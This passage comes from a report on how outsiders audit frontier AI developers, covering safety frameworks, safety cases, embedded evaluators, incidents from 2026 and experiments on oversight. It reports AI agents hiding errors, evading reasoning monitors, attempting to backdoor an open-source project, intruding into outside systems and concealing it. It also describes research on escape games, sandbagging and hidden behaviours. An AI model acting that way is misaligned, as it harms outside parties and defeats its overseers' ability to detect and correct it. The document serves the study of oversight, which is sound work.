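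An auditor may also have to choose between documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the laws in California and Europe. The new framework defines the risks it covers as those laws do. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". If an auditor reports only that OpenAI follows its framework, readers won't know which one is meant.

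To limit the damage when a company rewrites its framework, auditors could name the document and version they used, apply the version in force when the company made each decision, and report any conduct that an earlier version would have forbidden. A regulator could also require, say, 90 days' notice before a weaker rule takes effect. The company could still lower its standards, but outsiders would have time to object before it relied on the change.

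Shared standards would go further, because no company could change the criteria alone. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed common capability thresholds and said each company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argued that this would keep careful companies from falling behind, the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for withdrawing its promise.

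The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Under such a scheme, a company could no longer change the threshold on its own, but it would still measure its own models.

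### From frameworks to safety cases

OpenAI has also begun to supplement its general rules with arguments about particular models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult.

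OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. The company now has a safety case process through which it seeks stronger evidence of a model's alignment (that it behaves as its developers intend) throughout training. OpenAI expects this to slow releases but increase confidence in them, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

A safety case could help with the clauses that are hardest to audit. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer can safely promise something broad in its framework, such as sufficient safeguards, if it must then argue for each model that it has kept the promise.

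Some types of such arguments are harder to review than others. The simplest is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case of this kind that includes a buffer for future improvements. The buffer covers a year of improvements in the software and prompts people use with the model, and further training with more than a tenth of the original computing power. Once improvements exceeded the buffer, the developer would have to write a new case.

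OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold, so it can hardly argue that the model is too weak for serious cyberattacks. It has to argue that its safeguards work, that the model will not misuse its abilities, or both. But OpenAI also reported that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings weaken the evidence that the model is well behaved.

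A reviewer also has to work out how the conclusion of a safety case depends on its claims. Suppose a case makes four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true. If the conclusion depends on all four, it is about 66% likely to hold (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If any one is enough, the chance that all four are wrong is one in 10,000. A checklist that scored each claim at 90% would produce the same score either way.

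Someone also needs the authority to reject a weak case. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator acts on it. OpenAI has since brought in outside assessors. Its statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their first work as "complementing our safety cases". The assessors could expose a false claim in a case, but that is a narrower job than deciding whether the whole argument is good enough for training to continue.

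## Reviews and incidents inside frontier AI developers

A reviewer can judge a safety case or a framework only on the evidence the developer lets them see. By December 2026 Anthropic had given outside evaluators desks and laptops, and OpenAI had agreed to let in four organisations on narrower terms. Models from both companies had also attacked real computer systems that year, so one can ask whether such reviews would have caught the problem.

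An outsider's simplest task is to check whether a company keeps the promises in its framework. Homewood and colleagues describe how such a check could work in practice.

### Who reviews and what they see

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer and find that none is strong in every area. The large accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews and of protecting confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but have no record of compliance reviews. Consultancies, security auditors, law firms and small AI audit firms also have gaps. An accounting firm and an evaluation group could work together to fill each other's gaps, although staff may then be unsure who is responsible for what.

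The reviewer can draw on four kinds of information. The table applies them to an example from Homewood and colleagues, the promise that a model's safety case "remains accurate after deployment". This report adds the last column.

| Kind of information | Examples | What it could reveal about the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, published documents | Whether anyone is responsible for updating the case |
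| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails | Whether staff recorded the updates they were supposed to make |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads, watching a task from start to finish | Whether engineers who change the product tell the people who maintain the case |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the model still behaves as the case assumes |

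A reviewer who sees only the first kind can confirm little more than the company's good intentions. Giving access to the others takes more of the company's time and exposes more of its secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The same concern applies to AI evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

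### One promise, three methods

Suppose a company releases a model in March with a safety case that assumes human supervision. In May the company adds a feature that lets the model work unattended for days. Staff hold all their scheduled meetings, but nobody rewrites the safety case until September.

The reviewer could grade the promise as it stands, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This takes little work, and readers can match each grade to a sentence in the framework. But the grade depends on how the reviewer interprets "accurate". One reviewer might fail the company because the case was wrong for four months, while another might give partial credit because staff eventually corrected it.

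The second method turns the promise into a list of controls. Homewood and colleagues give five for this promise: two named people who monitor the safety case, an escalation procedure for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. The company in the example could have all five and be rated fully compliant, even though its safety case was wrong all summer.

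Reviewers using this method usually test a random selection of controls. If one of the five controls is missing and they test two, they have a 60% chance of overlooking it.

The third method grades the maturity of the process on a five-level scale, with level three as the usual target. Homewood and colleagues illustrate it with a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous thresholds, but it adapts easily:

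| Level | What it could mean for keeping a safety case accurate |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Staff revise the case when somebody happens to notice an error |
| 2. Repeatable | Staff follow a documented cycle of reviews |
| 3. Defined and managed | Every product change triggers a check, and staff measure how long the case stays out of date |
| 4. Sustained | Managers use those measurements to improve the process |
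| 5. Optimised | Outsiders confirm that the process is among the best anywhere |

The company would be at level two and would miss the target. The maturity scale gives the most useful result here because it shows that the review cycle was not tied to product changes. But the scale is expensive, and the company or a contractor it hires writes it and sets the target before the reviewer arrives.

A small extra step would catch the fault under any of the three methods. The reviewer could pick one deployed model, list every change since its release, and check whether the safety case covers each one. This requires operational and technical information, which is not included in the least demanding version of a review that Homewood and colleagues describe. In that version, the company would also publish only the fact that a review took place, and would not have to delay anything if it failed the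 review. In the most demanding version, the company would hold back certain actions until it complied in key areas.

### What the higher assurance levels would take

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the second, the auditor relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole company. At the third, the auditor makes still fewer assumptions and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, but only the fourth level can rule out significant deception.

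The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. To reach them, auditors need ways to examine material that is too sensitive to hand over. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI systems summarise or analyse it for them. Homewood and colleagues add that auditors can't safely access a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, until privacy technology improves. There are also too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research on these problems, and the leading companies to run early pilots.

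To rule out deception, the auditor also has to know that the records are complete, and sometimes even the company doesn't know this. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered that its own search for incidents had missed a batch of files.

### METR at Anthropic

By the end of 2026, Anthropic had given outsiders more access than any other developer had. It gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the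 redacted content.

Anthropic is planning three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic describes its aim in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

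METR's earlier reviews show why access to a developer's internal systems matters. To assess a risk report from February 2026, METR had five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a 2025 pilot, METR also interviewed key employees. Anthropic had selected or written most of this evidence, whereas an assessor who can search internal systems can find documents that nobody thought to offer.

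Even under the older terms, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence for concluding that the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low. In its May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. This adequacy review identified a weakness that a compliance review would have missed, because Anthropic had written and published the report as required.

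METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and let it use their models for free. Payment is therefore less of a threat to its independence than in most auditing. But METR still needs that access to do its work, and Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR also acknowledges that its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to recuse themselves.

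The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. The objection about social ties is also fair, though the May review is some evidence that those ties have not silenced METR. If the arrangement lasts, METR's access would probably be enough for an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level.

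### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow Anthropic's example. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The agreements are much narrower than METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods; interviews only with staff whom OpenAI authorises |
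| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run; a wider study of the monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any further access |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

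Apollo has good reason to ask its questions, because OpenAI had already reported that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised later versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact evidence simply because a finding is unfavourable.

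Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that colleagues skipped a test before a launch, and no log exists to prove it. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers can therefore learn from the refusals Apollo reports as well as from its findings.

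Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the organization's access is restricted and not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about such models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors will be able to read findings that the public can't. Any reassurance from the public report would therefore apply only to released models, which outsiders could already test to some extent.

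Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Few people would accept an auditor as independent while the company it audits was considering buying it, though this doesn't make Goodfire's research unreliable.

thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the job that Homewood and colleagues describe, and it came first in the list of duties when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in September. OpenAI's assessors may well discover something important about its models. But nobody will be able to cite their reports as evidence that the company kept the promises in its framework.

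OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase that also supports its commitments under a White House accord. It intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. A short pilot is a sensible way to work out security arrangements, but it would be worrying if its terms became permanent.

### The dismissed researchers

Assessors learn a lot from conversations with staff, so their work depends on how the company treats the people who talk to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical point of contact.

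KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives both sides' accounts. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him, and only orally, was the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told in an exit call that the company no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. OpenAI objected instead to Wang's access to an executive's email. Wang said the access was left over from earlier work and that the IT department had failed to remove it.

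OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. One of its research leaders wrote in a memo to staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence and may have legal reasons not to, while the researchers have an interest in their own version. But the effect on audits is much the same either way. Staff who remain at OpenAI know that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute partly about talking to evaluators. If they are unsure which conversations the company allows, the safe course is to say as little as possible. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation and worries about confidentiality agreements among the reasons employees censor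 themselves in front of reviewers.

thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three researchers wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Setting out these rules would take very little effort, and an assessor could then ask a sample of engineers whether they know them and have ever held something back. OpenAI told the press it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but its agreement with Apollo still lets it choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

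### Six people and 481 million transcripts

METR is well funded for a nonprofit, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI reportedly considered paying about 70 times that amount for Goodfire alone.

The difference in staff is harder to estimate. In the summer Wang guessed that the 1,386 signatories of a petition were 8% to 10% of everyone employed at frontier labs, which would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If Anthropic employed a fifth of those employees, it would have about 500 people for each of the six METR assessors.

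Jacob Krell, a security practitioner, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". With access to everything, the team has to read everything, and Krell expects it to spend most of its time just keeping up.

Anthropic's own search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test, a training exercise or other work. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them. A person who read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 120,000 a year. At that rate, six people would need nearly 670 years to read the whole set and about 13 years to read the filtered transcripts.

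Random sampling doesn't help much with rare events. If an assessor read 3,000 transcripts chosen at random and found no serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about one in 1,000. Across 481 million transcripts, that would still allow for about 481,000 incidents. Assessors have to use AI to search, as Anthropic did, and need to know how much the search misses.

But a small team can do a lot when its task is to find faults. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and got a similar result. Krell's objection therefore applies mainly to reports that find nothing wrong.

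### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Audits are supposed to catch what a developer misses, and several incidents in 2026 allow a rough test of whether they do. The table covers three involving Anthropic's Claude models.

| | UK government test, July | Intrusion during a cybersecurity test, January | False tip to the police, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who noticed** | A bystander and a software maintainer; separately, the testers' security team | Anthropic's staff, while assembling files for METR | Anthropic's staff; a police filter had already marked the tip as spam |
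| **How long it took** | The agent kept trying for 34 hours; the testers contained the incident about an hour after discovering it | About seven months | 72 days |
| **Had frameworks foreseen the risk?** | They cover cyberattacks and loss of control, but hardly consider harm caused by a safety test | As for the July test | No, the harm was far below the catastrophes they address |
| **Would an audit have looked there?** | Not an audit of Anthropic, which did not run the test | Yes, if the auditor had checked which tests had internet access | Only if it covered minor misbehaviour in everyday internal work |

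The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caused the first of these incidents by accident. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise, according to Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks and given them internet access to measure what they could do.

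In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that a bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The project's maintainer then rejected it. These two were the first to object, and neither had any connection to the test. AISI's security team later noticed unusual data leaving its systems and acted quickly, but a response time measured from that discovery leaves out the hours before anyone on the inside had noticed.

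An auditor of Anthropic would have had little reason to examine a government institute's test environment. Testers can evidently create risks themselves, so somebody needs to check them too. AISI (2026) has since worked on isolating and monitoring its tests.

AISI's follow-up also makes a model's written reasoning harder to use as evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An assessor who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the attack was an honest misunderstanding. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

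The January intrusion is the best evidence that outside review helps, though it helped indirectly. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A test environment that should have been sealed off had a live connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, the January intrusion. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic might not have found the case without having to prepare files for an outside reviewer.

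Anthropic then ran the search of 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is only moderately reassuring, because a search that catches 80% of incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that catches 48% would do so about 5% of the time. The four were also unusually alike, since all came from tests built by the same partner, and the staff knew about them when they designed the search. Planting some different incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of the share the search catches, and METR's assessors are well placed to do it.

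In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a larger group of less serious cases, in which models submitted forms on real websites, ran commands on a server or reached data they should not have been able to see. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

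The false police tip was one of these. On 18 July, while working through practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police that it remembered seeing someone near the scene of an unsolved killing. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example text and did not mean to deceive anyone. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

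No framework has a threshold for false police tips, nor would one be expected, but the incident matters because frameworks depend on companies knowing what their models are doing. A developer that took ten weeks to notice a harmless incident might take as long to notice a harmful one. An auditor could learn a lot from minor incidents by recording how long each went unnoticed and who found it, much as the Norwegian rail consultants learned more from one near miss than from rising survey scores.

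### Looking before release

OpenAI's incidents differ from Anthropic's mainly in where an auditor would have had to look to find them. In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into several organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. California's attorney general has sued the company and alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some of those incidents may prove trivial.

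Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual external test, run on the finished model shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would like to do more embedded work, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. The 11-day suspension of training in the autumn followed a containment failure in a research model, which a pre-release test would also have come too late to catch.

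OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its highest threshold, so a reviewer who checked compliance clause by clause could have missed the danger.

Outsiders with a wider brief had already identified the general risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about their internal use of AI agents with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which they operate without the company's permission, but not to make those deployments hard to shut down. It also expected the danger to grow substantially within months. The forecast was good, but METR had no power to make anyone act on it.

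METR and Redwood Research described their investigation of the Hugging Face attack as brief. METR later asked OpenAI for permission to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. In November, METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope that covers one training run.

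## Experiments on judging a more capable party

Schuett and colleagues' case for principles assumes that a regulator can judge practices it could not have designed. This is plausible only if checking work is easier than producing it, which is sometimes true. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people several minutes, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, whoever found it.

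The check is easy because the answer contains all the evidence. A prompt that defeats a safeguard is likewise all the evidence needed to show that the safeguard can fail, but failing to find such a prompt proves little. A proof can sometimes show that something does not exist. Euclid proved in a few lines that there is no largest prime, although the claim covers infinitely many numbers. But nobody can write such a proof for most safety claims, so the overseer has to search for faults, and a weaker overseer may search badly.

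Researchers can study this with AI systems because they can choose how capable each side is and they know the right answer.

### Success rates as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models compete in four games. A "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", which is usually the more capable model.

| Game | Houdini's task | Guard's task | Predicted Guard success at a 400-point gap |
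|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | Work out who the culprit is and vote them out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer against another debater | Pick the correct answer from the transcript | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Add a hidden fault to a program that still passes its tests | Inspect the code and flag it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape, with a third model deciding what happens | 9.4% |

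The points are Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as Houdini has a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The gap in the table is between the models' general ability ratings, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. They then estimated how a model's rating as Guard or Houdini changed with its general rating.

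The Guard may appear to do best in Debate only because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a player acting at random almost never wins the other games.

The percentages are predictions from fitted lines, and they already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Adding steps narrows each gap and makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard that would beat an equally capable Houdini 76% of the time faces one 500 points more capable. One direct check succeeds 15% of the time, two steps succeed 18% of the time, and three succeed 16% of the time.

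The games also differed in which side gained from being more capable. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, though they were no better at hiding one that worked. An overseer should therefore care a good deal about the form of the contest as well as the size of the capability gap.

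These were simple games, and Engels and colleagues accept that the backdoors were often obvious to humans. Nobody has given a regulator or a developer an Elo rating, so we can't use the table to estimate how often a real agency would fail.

### Two experts instead of one

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can judge a dispute between AI systems that know more than they do. The 507 human judges answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

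Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison format called consultancy, a single expert argued under questioning for one answer, which could be true or false. Accuracy in consultancy was effectively unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

A regulator's review of a developer's safety case resembles a consultancy, in that the developer argues that the system is safe and the regulator asks questions. The experiment suggests paying a second team, with the same access, to argue that the system is unsafe. This seems well worth trying, although judges in the debates were still right only about 58% of the time. Combining several human judges through weighted voting did better, with 65.3% accuracy.

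Debate was less reliable for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be chance (p = 0.068). An agency hoping to use a cheap AI judge to make up for a lack of staff would need to test that judge first. It would also have little precedent to follow. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a frontier developer using methods of this kind in production.

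Carro and colleagues also found that when similar judges deliberated in a panel, a correct minority adopted the majority's view more often than an incorrect minority did, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Audit teams drawn from one firm or research group might have the same weakness.

A model trained to please a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking. One possible cause is the capability gap between model and judge, and another is the judge's own limitations. If the gap is the cause, a regulator has to improve as fast as developers do, but if the judge's limitations are, a capable enough regulator could remain adequate as developers advance. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares the two explanations using small models. Its judges were mostly at least as large as the models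 they judged, so it can't settle the question for a regulator that is less capable than the developers it oversees.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Unlike the judge of a debate, who knows what the question is, an auditor often has to work out what might be wrong before checking anything.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI investigator could identify behaviours planted in 56 models. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to confess it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, sometimes with extra tools, then made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

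The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped with some targets but did worse overall than the best tools that only used its outputs. On the models hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

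The investigator was probably more capable than its targets, which were based on an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, so a capability gap can't explain its failures. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to think of the right hypothesis. For example, one target became steadily more peppy as a conversation went on, and the investigator often reported flattery even though it had summaries that described the increasing pep.

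A good tool can supply the idea an investigator is missing. Another target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which ordinary questioning rarely revealed. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts across two versions of the model.

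These catch rates were measured, whereas those in the earlier examples were invented. If 30 of 100 developers were deficient and auditors caught 58% of those, about 15% of clean reports would be wrong. If auditors caught only 22%, 25% of clean reports would be wrong. Real faults may be harder to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure the rate of false accusations.

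*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could distinguish models that hide their abilities during tests from harmless ones. One team prepared five models, some of which hid an ability while the others were harmless but had odd habits. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, then another 80 with permission to train the models. In both rounds, the auditors misclassified most of the models, flagging some harmless ones and missing some that hid an ability. The extra access helped somewhat.

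The exercise involved only one auditing team and a handful of models. Another team had trained those models specifically to fool the auditors, which fits a malicious developer better than a careless one. A little training on the test itself brought out the hidden abilities, even when the auditors could not tell which models had been hiding them. A regulator could require this training before every dangerous-capability test without first showing that a model was hiding anything.

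### Proofs too long for any human judge

The best case for weak judges comes from mathematics, but even there specialists can be slow to find errors. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, several experts spent two months checking it before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took another year to repair it.

In 2026 dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite a proof of the theorem as 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which the author must spell out every step, however trivial. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

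In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to check. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a day after the announcement, the nonprofit that develops Lean had run the proof through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in it.

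A formal check can also find errors in experts' proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, originally took about 100 mathematicians some 15,000 pages to prove. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents produced a Lean version in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a flaw in a published argument for one of the theorems involved, which they then had to prove another way.

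The kernel is far less capable than the systems that write these proofs, but checking whether a step is valid doesn't require knowing why the author chose it. The proof also contains all the evidence, so checking it doesn't require access to the author's records or a judgment of the author's honesty. Once everyone agrees on the statement to be proved, very little of the capability gap in expertise, information, resources or speed remains.

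People still have to agree on the statement to be proved. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part of the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Five outside physicists confirmed that the statement in Lean matched the problem. They said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They could still give a sound verdict because a machine had checked the logic, so they only had to check the statement.

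The checker can have faults too, and Lean (2026) has fixed several that could have let through an invalid proof written to exploit them. Programmers have written versions of the checker in different languages, so a bug in one is less likely to go unnoticed.

### Which safety claims have this form

Lean's developers originally meant it for verifying that software works as intended, so some claims about an AI developer's systems could be verified in the same way. The table sorts five claims by how much of each a machine could verify.

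| Claim | What a machine could check | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model is the one that staff tested | Whether the two files have the same digital fingerprint | Whether the company runs any other model |
| The model scored 48% on this test | The score, by running the test again | Whether the test measures the danger |
| The isolation software blocks every outside connection | A proof about the program's code | Whether staff installed it everywhere and set it up correctly |
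| The safeguards stop people from getting help with a weapon | Any single prompt that defeats them | What counts as help, and whether other prompts would work |
| This organisation has a safe culture | Nothing beyond scraps, such as the dates of incident reports | Nearly everything |

Even the third claim can mislead. A correct proof about isolation software would not have prevented Anthropic's January intrusion if the software had not been running.

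The fourth claim has no exact statement to prove. A developer could prove that a filter blocks every request on a list, but someone would still have to decide whether the list was complete. The fifth claim is even further from being provable, because nobody has an exact definition of a safe culture.

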